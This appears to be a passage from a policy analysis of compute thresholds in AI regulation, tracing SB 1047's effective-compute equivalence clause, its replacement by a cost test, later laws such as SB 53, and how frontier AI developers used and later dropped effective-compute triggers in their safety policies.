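|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 in 2024 | Similar performance on common benchmarks, or similar general capability |
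| March 20 | More than 10^26 in 2024 | Enough compute to expect performance at least similar to that of a 2024 model above 10^26 |
| April 8 to May 16 | More than 10^26 | Same as March 20 |
| June 5 | More than 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | None |
| September 3 (final) | Same as June 5 until 2027, then a number chosen by a state agency, still at a cost above $100 million | Covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25, at a cost above $10 million (the agency could also change this FLOP number from 2027) |

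The February draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had the loosest wording. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on the usual benchmarks, "as determined by industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations". It also covered a model that fell below "the relevant threshold" on one benchmark but had similar general capability, though neither the bill nor any other source set such a threshold for any benchmark.

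In March, Wiener cut the wording about general capability and the reference to standard-setting organizations. The new clause covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would rely on benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of the most advanced models.

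The March text also had the words "in 2024" in the plain FLOP test. Under a literal reading, a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2026 would not have met that test, and the law would have covered it only through the equivalence clause. In its April 2024 analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the words had been left in by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The April 8 text deleted them from the FLOP test but kept them in the equivalence clause. The clause had the same wording in the April 16 text and was still in the May 16 version. The Senate then passed the bill 32 to 1.

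### How an anchor year makes an effective-compute test

The words "in 2024" in the equivalence clause made that year's training methods the baseline for comparing a new model, as in a calculation of effective compute. The clause therefore covered a model if its effective compute, measured against 2024 methods, was above roughly 10^26 FLOP.

If efficiency triples each year, a typical model trained in 2027 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a multiplier of 27 and an effective compute of 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the clause would cover it.

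If the drafters had removed "in 2024" from both places, the clause would have compared a model with others above 10^26 FLOP without giving their date, which would most naturally mean models trained at about the same time. The typical 2027 model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would be no more efficient than the models in that group, so it would not be covered. The clause would have caught only unusually efficient models, such as one distilled from a much stronger model. Fixing the drafting error this way could therefore have turned a threshold that tracked capability into something close to an ordinary FLOP threshold.

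The clause set the year and the compute threshold but left open most of the other choices needed in an effective-compute law. It did not name benchmarks, assign weights, or specify whether the 2024 model used for comparison should use the best methods of that year or ordinary ones. Even the year was imprecise, because if efficiency tripled annually, methods from December 2024 would be almost three times as efficient as those from January.

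There may also have been no 2024 model above 10^26 FLOP to compare with. Wiener told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 FLOP, and the two models with estimates above 10^26 on Epoch AI's public list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, both came out in 2025. Someone would then have had to extrapolate from smaller models, but by less than a factor of three, because Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is much safer than the extrapolations researchers make when they compare today's methods with those of 2012.

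One advantage of the wording "could reasonably be expected" over a measured multiplier was that a developer could apply the test before training, using its planned compute and what it knew about its own methods. But the developer had to predict benchmark scores, and a prosecutor could later argue that its prediction was unreasonable.

The clause also covered some kinds of progress more clearly than others. A developer who expected reasoning training to bring a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1-high would probably have had to treat the model as covered. Distilled models are less clear. The clause referred to a "sufficiently large" quantity of computing power, and a developer could have argued that a distilled model's strength came from the teacher model rather than from the compute used to train the student.

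### Arguments over the clause

The Senate committee presented the clause as the bill's answer to critics who had pointed out that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might soon be too high, because training was quickly becoming more efficient. The clause was meant to keep the law applying to models powerful enough to cause critical harm, which the bill defined to include mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

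A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the definition. The committee quotes them as writing that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. They also complained that it equated size with risk, and so would miss small dangerous models and burden large responsible ones.

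These objections conflict. A plain FLOP number would have been more certain, but it would have gone out of date faster and missed more small models. The coalition's complaint about small models supports an equivalence clause or a direct test of dangerous abilities, and a direct test would have been even less certain in 2024.

The committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity. It asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used", and Wiener promised to work on the problem. The February draft had at least named standard-setting organizations. The bill also created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance to developers. The drafters could have told that office to publish a list of benchmarks and the scores that counted as equivalent.

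This uncertainty mattered because the bill imposed heavy duties. Before training, the developer of a covered model had to secure it against theft, add a means of shutting it down, and write a detailed safety protocol, unless the model qualified for an exemption. The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

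The bill required operators of large computing clusters to collect a customer's identity and business purpose when the customer used enough compute to train a covered model. An operator can count a customer's operations, but under the equivalence clause, the number needed to train a covered model depended on the customer's training methods, which the operator usually can't see. Better benchmarks would not have solved this problem. A workable version would have needed a separate FLOP threshold for cloud companies.

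*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports other critics' fear that the clause would lead the law to ensnare smaller models over time. It describes these as models with similar general capability that did strictly worse on any given benchmark. That description fits the February draft better than the March wording, which judged similarity by benchmarks alone.

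The underlying worry was still sound. If efficiency tripled each year and computation also got cheaper, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would cost little more than $1 million by 2027. A bill that Wiener described as aimed at the largest developers would have covered small startups and some university groups within three years.

The bill addressed this in a provision that received less attention. Under the April 16 text, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training a model if it expected the model to do worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe, and to have no greater general capability. The comparison model could be one that the bill did not cover and that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had an exemption. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, but an honest mistake was not a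 violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until the developer complied.

The clause and the exemption worked together fairly sensibly. The equivalence clause fixed the lower limit at the level of a 2024 model, while the exemption's limit rose as developers showed that stronger models were safe. If a 2026 model turned out to be harmless, a startup with a weaker model in 2027 could point to it and avoid most of the duties. Only a model at least as strong as the best one shown to be safe would need the full set of precautions.

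The exemption considerably reduced the burden on small developers, but it didn't guarantee that the bill would leave them alone. To claim it, a small company would still have needed legal advice and a sworn statement, and might have had to rely on tests that a larger competitor had run and not published.

### The switch to a cost test

The California Legislature's amended text of June 5 removed the equivalence clause. The new definition covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The developer would assess the cost at the time of training, and the state would adjust the dollar threshold for inflation from 2026.

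MultiState describes the amendment as a response to industry concerns. Wiener defended the amended bill, saying it focused on "well-resourced developers" and left startups "free to innovate without any new burdens". On the bill sponsors' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* similarly said that the vast majority of startups would not be covered. Another answer on the same page still said the bill applied to "other models with similar capabilities", which was no longer true.

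At first the cost test made little difference, because 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. But the thresholds in the two designs move in opposite directions over time. The table assumes that efficiency triples each year and the price of computation halves every two years, and it does not adjust for inflation.

| Year | FLOP needed for coverage under the equivalence clause | FLOP needed for coverage under the cost test |
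|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

By 2027 the thresholds would differ by a factor of about 75. A developer using typical 2027 methods could stay just under the cost limit, and so outside the law, while training a model with an effective compute of about 7.6 × 10^27, measured against 2024.

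The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection within days in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, writing that the bill had previously "strengthened over time" and would now weaken as computation became cheaper and methods improved. He thought the exemption had already dealt with harmless models and that opponents had misrepresented it. But he hoped the change would matter little, since the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model and would be the first to train the most dangerous ones.

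Some supporters of regulation were less troubled. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, who had earlier proposed a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reasoned that the first dangerous model would probably be expensive, and that governments would have had years to respond by the time one could be trained for $100 million. The commenter thought the two exceptions, a dangerous model arriving very soon or a sudden jump in training methods, were unlikely.

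This is a reasonable defense of a frontier-tracking threshold. But it depends on governments using the years between the first dangerous model and the cheap copies to pass another law or build defenses, which the bill did not require them to do.

### An agency that could raise the threshold but hardly lower it

After the June 5 amendment, the bill had no mechanism for adjusting the FLOP number. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that the Frontier Model Division update the number by regulation starting in 2027, so that it reflected technological developments and applied to the models most likely to enable critical harm.

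The committee saw reasons to either lower or raise the compute threshold. Better data and architectures might make a 10^25 FLOP model dangerous, which would require a lower threshold. Or 10^26 FLOP models might prove harmless, and the state would waste effort on them once models of 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP existed.

But the agency could not change the $100 million cost test. If the price of computation halves every two years, $100 million buys about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. Lowering the FLOP number to 10^25 would have covered no additional models, because any run between 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^26 would have cost less than $100 million. Only raising the number above 2.8 × 10^26 would have changed which models were covered. The committee recognized part of the problem, writing that the legislature might have to change the cost test if cheaper models became dangerous.

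The same amendments removed the limited duty exemption. The committee found it confusing to ask developers about the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. It also thought it made little sense to exempt some models when the bill was based on the idea that all models above a certain size are risky. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticized the change as making the bill more costly without improving safety. Within about two weeks, the bill had lost both its coverage of capable small models and its exemption for harmless large ones.

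The committee was also uneasy about fine-tuning. Under its amendments, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. But OpenAI's documentation suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate, could begin to change a model's behavior. GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning far below any plausible FLOP threshold could therefore matter, and the committee hoped the agency would adjust the 3 × 10^25 figure as evidence came in.

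The enrolled bill, the final text the California Legislature sent to the governor, gave the Government Operations Agency the power to revise the numbers, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency issued no regulation by 2027, the original numbers would stay in force. The bill also kept the cost test, which Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, describes as a way to exclude models developed by small companies.

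### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he criticized it for regulating only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill's strict requirements applied to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk.

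The Chamber of Commerce coalition had made much the same argument about size in April, when the bill still had its equivalence clause. The argument was stronger by September, because Wiener had removed the clause and added a cost test to reassure companies that the bill covered only expensive models.

The clause would have addressed only part of Newsom's objection. It covered small models that matched large ones in general performance, so it would not have covered a specialized biology model that scored poorly on ordinary benchmarks. Most measures of effective compute would also miss such a model. The clause also did not deal with how people use a model.

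Newsom probably would not have signed a bill that kept the clause. According to MultiState, he had warned against overregulating AI in a speech shortly before the June amendment. A version that covered smaller developers each year would have given him a different reason to veto it. His veto message is good evidence that size alone is hard to defend as a measure of danger, but it does little to show that he wanted an effective-compute test.

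### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of outside experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's measured abilities and its effects once people use it. The experts advised against generic measures of company size, such as the number of employees. They considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures but thought it usually worked best combined with others. They wrote that tests of a model's risks and evidence of its actual effects were promising but had practical problems.

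The experts wanted governments to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. The agency in SB 1047 could not have replaced the measure, because it could only set a different amount of compute.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, with no equivalence clause or training-cost test. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the most demanding ones, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

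Like President Biden's executive order, the law still defines danger by what a model can do and uses a FLOP count to decide who must look for it. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the harms it covers include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

One advantage of dropping the cost test is that lowering SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP would immediately make more models frontier models, although the revenue test would still exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Another is that a large developer can't drop out of the law simply because the same training run costs less, since its revenue doesn't fall when computation gets cheaper.

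The process for updating the definition is weaker than in SB 1047. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The legislature would have to pass a new law to change the compute threshold.

SB 53 also directs the department to aim for a definition of a frontier model that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Raw compute does better than effective compute on all three. The department could still recommend an equivalence clause, but most of its instructions weigh against one.

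The department is more likely to recommend a higher threshold, since the leading models now use roughly 10^27 FLOP. But it must align its advice with a federal definition where this is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so it would have a reason to recommend lowering California's threshold if Congress adopted the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic has proposed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature tried a narrower correction in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

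This clause was much less vague than the one in SB 1047. A developer knows whether it used another model's outputs to train its own, and nobody needs to estimate what a 2024 model would have scored. But the clause addressed only one source of efficiency, so a model that reached the same level of capability through better data or reinforcement learning remained outside the definition.

Whether a model met the $5 million minimum also depended on which compute was counted. In the earlier example of a 50-billion-parameter student, training the student alone took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $3 million at Clark's 2024 prices. Adding the compute used to run the teacher brings the total to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $24 million. The clause would have covered the student only if the teacher's compute was included. The clause also mattered only for large companies, because the main duties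 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's, it applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025.

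### Why the clause disappeared

The drafting history doesn't show that an equivalence clause is unworkable, because no developer ever had to apply SB 1047's clause and no agency or court ever interpreted it. The Senate passed the bill with the clause included, and Wiener removed the clause two or three weeks later in an amendment meant to reassure industry.

The clause did not specify the benchmarks, and it gave cloud companies a test they could not apply. This made it too uncertain for a law with large penalties. But the committee that pointed out the lack of clarity asked the drafters to improve the wording rather than remove the clause. They could have had the Frontier Model Division publish benchmarks, minimum scores and a separate FLOP number for cloud companies. Instead, they gave the division power over a compute threshold, but the cost test prevented it from lowering that threshold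 in practice.

Better wording would not have satisfied the critics who objected to the clause's reach. A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability has to cover cheaper models each year, and a more precise definition of equivalence would have made this more obvious. Wiener had to choose between covering those models and promising startups that the bill would not affect them. He dropped the clause mainly so he could make that promise, although the clause's vagueness made it easier to give up.

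Any legislature that revives the idea could reduce the burden by restoring something like the limited duty exemption, or by asking developers of small models only to notify the state. It would still have to defend applying a frontier AI law to training runs that cost about a million dollars, which neither Wiener nor SB 53's drafters were prepared to do.

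## How AI developers used effective compute in their own safety policies

Before SB 1047 appeared in February 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had safety policies under which they planned to retest their models for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Google DeepMind adopted a similar policy that May. All three have since replaced the set factor with a judgment about how much a model has improved.

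### What each trigger set off

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a short preliminary check of a model, followed by a full assessment only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed. A fourfold increase in effective compute was enough to meet this standard.

Anthropic hoped to finish the full assessment within about a month. Staff had to map out how people might misuse the model, test a version without its safety training, and forecast how much the results would improve with further training. If they could not show that the model was well short of a dangerous ability, Anthropic would treat the model as having it and strengthen its safeguards.

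OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI would then rate the model's risk from low to critical on cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act on its own. It would not release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place, or keep developing one that still rated critical.

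OpenAI promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during training runs, according to its own summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. If the chips run at a steady speed, the last doubling takes up half the run. A 90-day run would therefore need tests at about day 45 and day 90, plus several earlier ones.

The framework does not explain how OpenAI would measure effective compute. It also lists algorithmic breakthroughs separately, which is odd because a better algorithm raises effective compute by definition. OpenAI may have wanted a backup in case its measurements missed a new method.

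Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, said the company was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model did well enough on these tests to suggest that a dangerous ability was close, the company would draw up a response plan.

Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would roughly correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. This fits the common advice to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, which would give a model trained with six times the compute about 2.4 times (the square root of 6) as many parameters. But the estimate assumes the whole increase comes from raw compute, and a company with better methods could reach the same effective compute with a smaller model.

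### How often the triggers would apply

The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that raw training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. The table combines that rate with two of the yearly efficiency estimates given above.

| Increase that triggers tests | Raw compute only | Efficiency improves 3× a year | Efficiency improves 10× a year |
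|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 4× | 10.3 months | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
| 6× | 13.4 months | 7.9 months | 5.5 months |

Adjusting for efficiency would trigger tests roughly twice as often as using raw compute. These are industry averages, and any one company improves in jumps.

Google DeepMind's three-month rule would usually have applied well before its sixfold trigger. Anthropic also had a time limit. By 2025 it was six months, about as long as a fourfold increase in effective compute would take if efficiency tripled each year. The effective-compute trigger therefore mattered at both companies mainly when a model improved unusually fast.

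### The margin between tests

A company that tests its models only at intervals needs a safety margin, because a model might become dangerous between tests. Google DeepMind planned to design "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model while it would still need at least six times as much effective compute to gain a dangerous ability.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. The early warning tests start flagging it at D/6 or below, so a model they don't flag must be below D/6. If the company tests again before effective compute has grown sixfold, the model will still be below D at the next test.

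This only works if the company measures growth correctly. If it thinks effective compute has grown sixfold when the true figure is twelvefold, the model could be at almost 2D before anyone tests it again. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also had a sixfold margin but required tests at every fourfold increase. That left room for Anthropic to underestimate growth by a factor of 1.5.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed that policy. Its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, and it dropped the fixed margin from the next version.

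A regulator setting a legal threshold would have to decide how much effective compute makes a model dangerous, even if it could measure effective compute perfectly. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still could not confidently predict what a sixfold increase would do.

### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's Version 2.2 defines effective compute more fully than the other two policies do. It uses the usual comparison with a baseline model trained with more compute. The baseline for the fourfold trigger was the last model Anthropic had fully assessed.

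That choice of baseline avoids several difficulties a legislature would face. Anthropic still had the older model's data and code, and could use that model's training records to predict how the same method would perform with four times the compute. This is a short extrapolation, but under a law with a fixed 2023 baseline it would get longer every year.

Because Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, several small increases could also add up to require a new assessment. Suppose Anthropic fully assessed one model, then trained a second with three times its effective compute and a third with 1.5 times the second's. Neither step is a fourfold increase, but the third model has 4.5 times the effective compute of the first, so it would need a full assessment.

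Other parts of the definition were less settled. Anthropic planned to combine results from several datasets during pretraining, but the policy does not specify how to weight them. Anthropic called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric. A company can leave the central measurement open in its own policy, but a court would struggle to enforce a law that did so.

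The definition also covers only pretrained models, so it leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. If OpenAI built o1-high from GPT-4o, for example, measuring the underlying pretrained model would have shown no increase in effective compute, even though o1-high scored much higher than GPT-4o.

Anthropic had no metric for improvements from fine-tuning, better prompts and software that helps a model act on its own, so it also required a full assessment once six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order one earlier.

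The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to test often rather than well, so it doubled the limit in October 2024. But the longer limit gave unmeasured improvements more time to build up. If efficiency across all training improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it improves 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

### A rule that could stop training

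In Version 2.2, Anthropic also used effective compute to limit which models it would train. It promised that if it had a model requiring stronger security than it could yet provide, it would not train another of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". Staff would monitor any new model during pretraining and pause the run if it caught up with the existing one.

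Overestimating effective compute could have stopped a training run unnecessarily. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, and leaving that many idle would cost about $24 million a month at the $2 per chip per hour that Clark assumed. Underestimating effective compute could have left Anthropic with a second model that it could not protect from theft.

This shows that Anthropic was willing to attach an expensive consequence to the measure. But the rule didn't require a scaling law, which is the hardest part of the calculation. To find out whether a new model has at least 1x the effective compute of an old one, staff only need to check whether it performs at least as well on the same tests. A legal threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP would require a scaling law.

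### Applying the trigger

Anthropic reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the fourfold threshold, so the increase in effective compute did not by itself require a full assessment. Anthropic still ran capability tests on the model, and its policy page links to an overview of them. Anthropic could therefore use the threshold before release to tell whether the compute increase required a full assessment, but the threshold did not determine whether it tested the model at all.

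It is hard to say whether the answer was right, because an outsider would need the baseline model's scaling curve, the test data and the weights to repeat the calculation. A mistake would have had limited consequences, since Anthropic's time limit would have required a full assessment within a few months anyway.

Anthropic reported in its October 2024 review that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, but a precise trigger is still only useful if the tests that follow are good.

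### What replaced the numbers

Google DeepMind was the first to drop its numerical interval. On February 4, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) adopted Version 2.0 of its framework, whose main text does not include the sixfold interval. The company instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. The text does not explain the change. Google DeepMind had planned to fully implement the first version by early 2025, so the sixfold interval may never have been in regular use.

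By April 2026, Google DeepMind had a more detailed procedure, set out in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The company assesses every new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, staff look for "material" increases in performance, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origins. The company runs another full assessment only if such an increase could also undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

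Staff make this check after a post-training run, so they can account for gains that a pretraining measurement would miss. But the framework sets no number for a "material" increase. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

OpenAI removed the doubling rule in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) applies to any new or updated release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and unexpectedly capable distilled models. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, a group of OpenAI leaders decides.

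The framework's change log does not mention the doubling rule, but the introduction suggests a reason for dropping it. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training", which let it release better models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that it could run on every model the framework covers, with slower expert studies where necessary. If it is practical to test every release, a company has less need for a trigger to choose which ones to test.

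Anthropic kept its numerical threshold for effective compute the longest. In early February 2026, it was still using Version 2.2 of its safety policy, but it had also promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. It did not define "clearly exceeding" with a number.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the fourfold trigger with a regular schedule, under which Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis, though the policy does not define "significantly".

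Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, none of them specifically about effective compute. It argued that pausing alone might only let less careful competitors set the pace. It also wrote that AI was developing too fast to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. The second reason counts against any fixed formula, including one based on effective compute.

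### Where the idea survived

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still refers to "significantly more capable" models, but it uses the idea behind effective compute for a different purpose, to identify when AI systems start to speed up AI research dramatically. One sign would be capabilities improving twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI's contribution to the research must also plausibly explain much of the increase. Steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI tools.

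Anthropic explains what twice as fast means with an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At twice that rate, two years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold (9 × 9) scaleup. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define and has revised the wording twice since February.

OpenAI has moved away from using compute to describe AI that can do AI research by itself. In 2023, its example was a model that found and confirmed a twofold gain in compute efficiency. The 2025 framework instead measures progress in model generations. AI would reach the critical level if it made improvements like the one from o1 to o3 possible in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

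### Separate policies for legal compliance

OpenAI now addresses its legal duties in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework. The new document covers frontier models as California's SB 53 defines them and models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act, so it relies on those laws' FLOP thresholds. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document.

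OpenAI's legal framework uses compute much as Heim and Koessler recommended. A FLOP count helps determine which models the framework covers, and OpenAI then uses tests and expert judgment to decide how dangerous each one is. But this is weak evidence of which measure OpenAI prefers, because it has to comply with the thresholds that legislators chose.

### The argument from company practice

Supporters of effective compute can fairly say that Anthropic used the measure successfully. The company had a definition, a baseline and a threshold, and used them to classify a commercial model before release. Heim and Koessler rated effective compute as only moderately easy to measure, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a company with its own training records can measure it.

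Anthropic compared each model with a recent one of its own, so its results did not have to be comparable with OpenAI's. A law would need measurements that are comparable across companies, which are harder to make. A regulator could not solve this by multiplying together a company's past comparisons, because the errors would multiply too. Suppose a company reports three successive fourfold increases, for a 64-fold increase in total, and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The true total could be anywhere from 19-fold to 216-fold.

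Under these policies, a wrong estimate usually meant that a company ran its tests too early or too late, but under a law it could determine whether the company had any duties at all and whether a regulator could fine it for ignoring them. No outside body checked the companies' estimates. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results, but not of the effective-compute figure that would help determine when to run the tests.

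The companies' decisions to drop their numbers are harder to interpret. The growing importance of reasoning and post-training probably explains them in part, since Anthropic never found a way to include post-training gains and OpenAI cited reasoning when it revised its framework. Cheaper automated tests also made a trigger less necessary. But companies also had a less admirable reason to prefer vague wording, which is that it makes failures harder to show. Anthropic could report that it had missed a deadline by three days only because it had set one, and it is much harder to show that a company has failed to test its models "regularly".

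All three companies chose judgments about capability for their own policies rather than going back to raw training compute, which suggests that they did not consider a FLOP count a better guide to when a model needs new tests. Legislators can't easily do the same, because a law that applied to "significantly more capable" models would raise the same questions as SB 1047's equivalence clause, and companies would have a strong incentive to answer them in their own favor.

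Anthropic's advice to legislators is more informative than OpenAI's compliance document, because Anthropic was free to recommend any measure. Anthropic had used effective compute in its own policy for more than two years, but the compute threshold it proposed for federal law in 2026 was in raw FLOP.

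## Whether a developer can know in advance that the law applies

Anthropic could change its own definition of effective compute at any time, but a company cannot change a statute. Before paying for a training run, it needs to know whether the run will bring legal duties and the risk of a fine. Lawyers call this predictability legal certainty, and it is probably the strongest argument for raw compute.

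In the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler that developers can estimate raw compute before training but can reliably determine capabilities only afterward. Developers also can't reliably determine effective compute until after training.

### One training run under two triggers

Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data. Training it would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $25 million at Clark's 2024 prices. One law sets its threshold at 10^26 raw FLOP, and another at 10^26 effective FLOP measured against 2024 methods. The developer thinks its methods are 3 to 10 times as efficient as those of 2024.

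Erben and colleagues describe how a developer learns more about its compute as a project advances. The table applies their timings to this hypothetical run and adds a row for post-training.

| Stage | Timing | Raw compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | At most 5 × 10^25, given the chips available | A guess |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | 2 to 3 × 10^25 | A guess based on earlier models |
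| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | About 2.4 × 10^25 | First measurements, on small models |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | 2.4 × 10^25 | Forecast of 7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 |
| End of main training run | 2–6 months after it starts | 2.4 × 10^25 | Measured for the pretrained model |
| End of post-training | Weeks or months later | 2.9 × 10^25 | Measured for the finished model |

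When the developer commits its chips, it knows that the first law won't apply, because even a 30% error would leave it far below 10^26. It can't tell whether the second law will apply until it has spent the $25 million, and even then, post-training could change the answer.

The developer can also control raw training compute more easily, since it can stay below the threshold by ending the run early. To stay below an effective-compute threshold, it would have to keep testing the partly trained model and guess how much post-training would add.

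Forecasts can be better than this example implies. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. But near the threshold, a developer with a very good forecast of loss may still not know whether its model will cross it. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.01 in loss moved a model across the threshold. Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss, and Heim and Koessler called forecasts of performance "highly unreliable" in 2024.

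Raw compute is less predictable when a developer keeps updating one model instead of doing a single large run, because the developer never commits to the total all at once. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer notify the regulator once it commits to a training plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

A raw compute threshold that changes often also creates uncertainty. If a regulator reviews the threshold twice a year, it could change during a six-month training run. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish a non-binding range in which they expect future thresholds to fall.

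### When the duties begin

How early a developer needs to know whether the law applies depends on what the law requires it to do. California's SB 53 covers a developer that has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's copy of the law. This wording works for raw compute because a company can plan how many operations to use. It would work badly for effective compute because a company can't be sure its model will reach the performance it hopes for.

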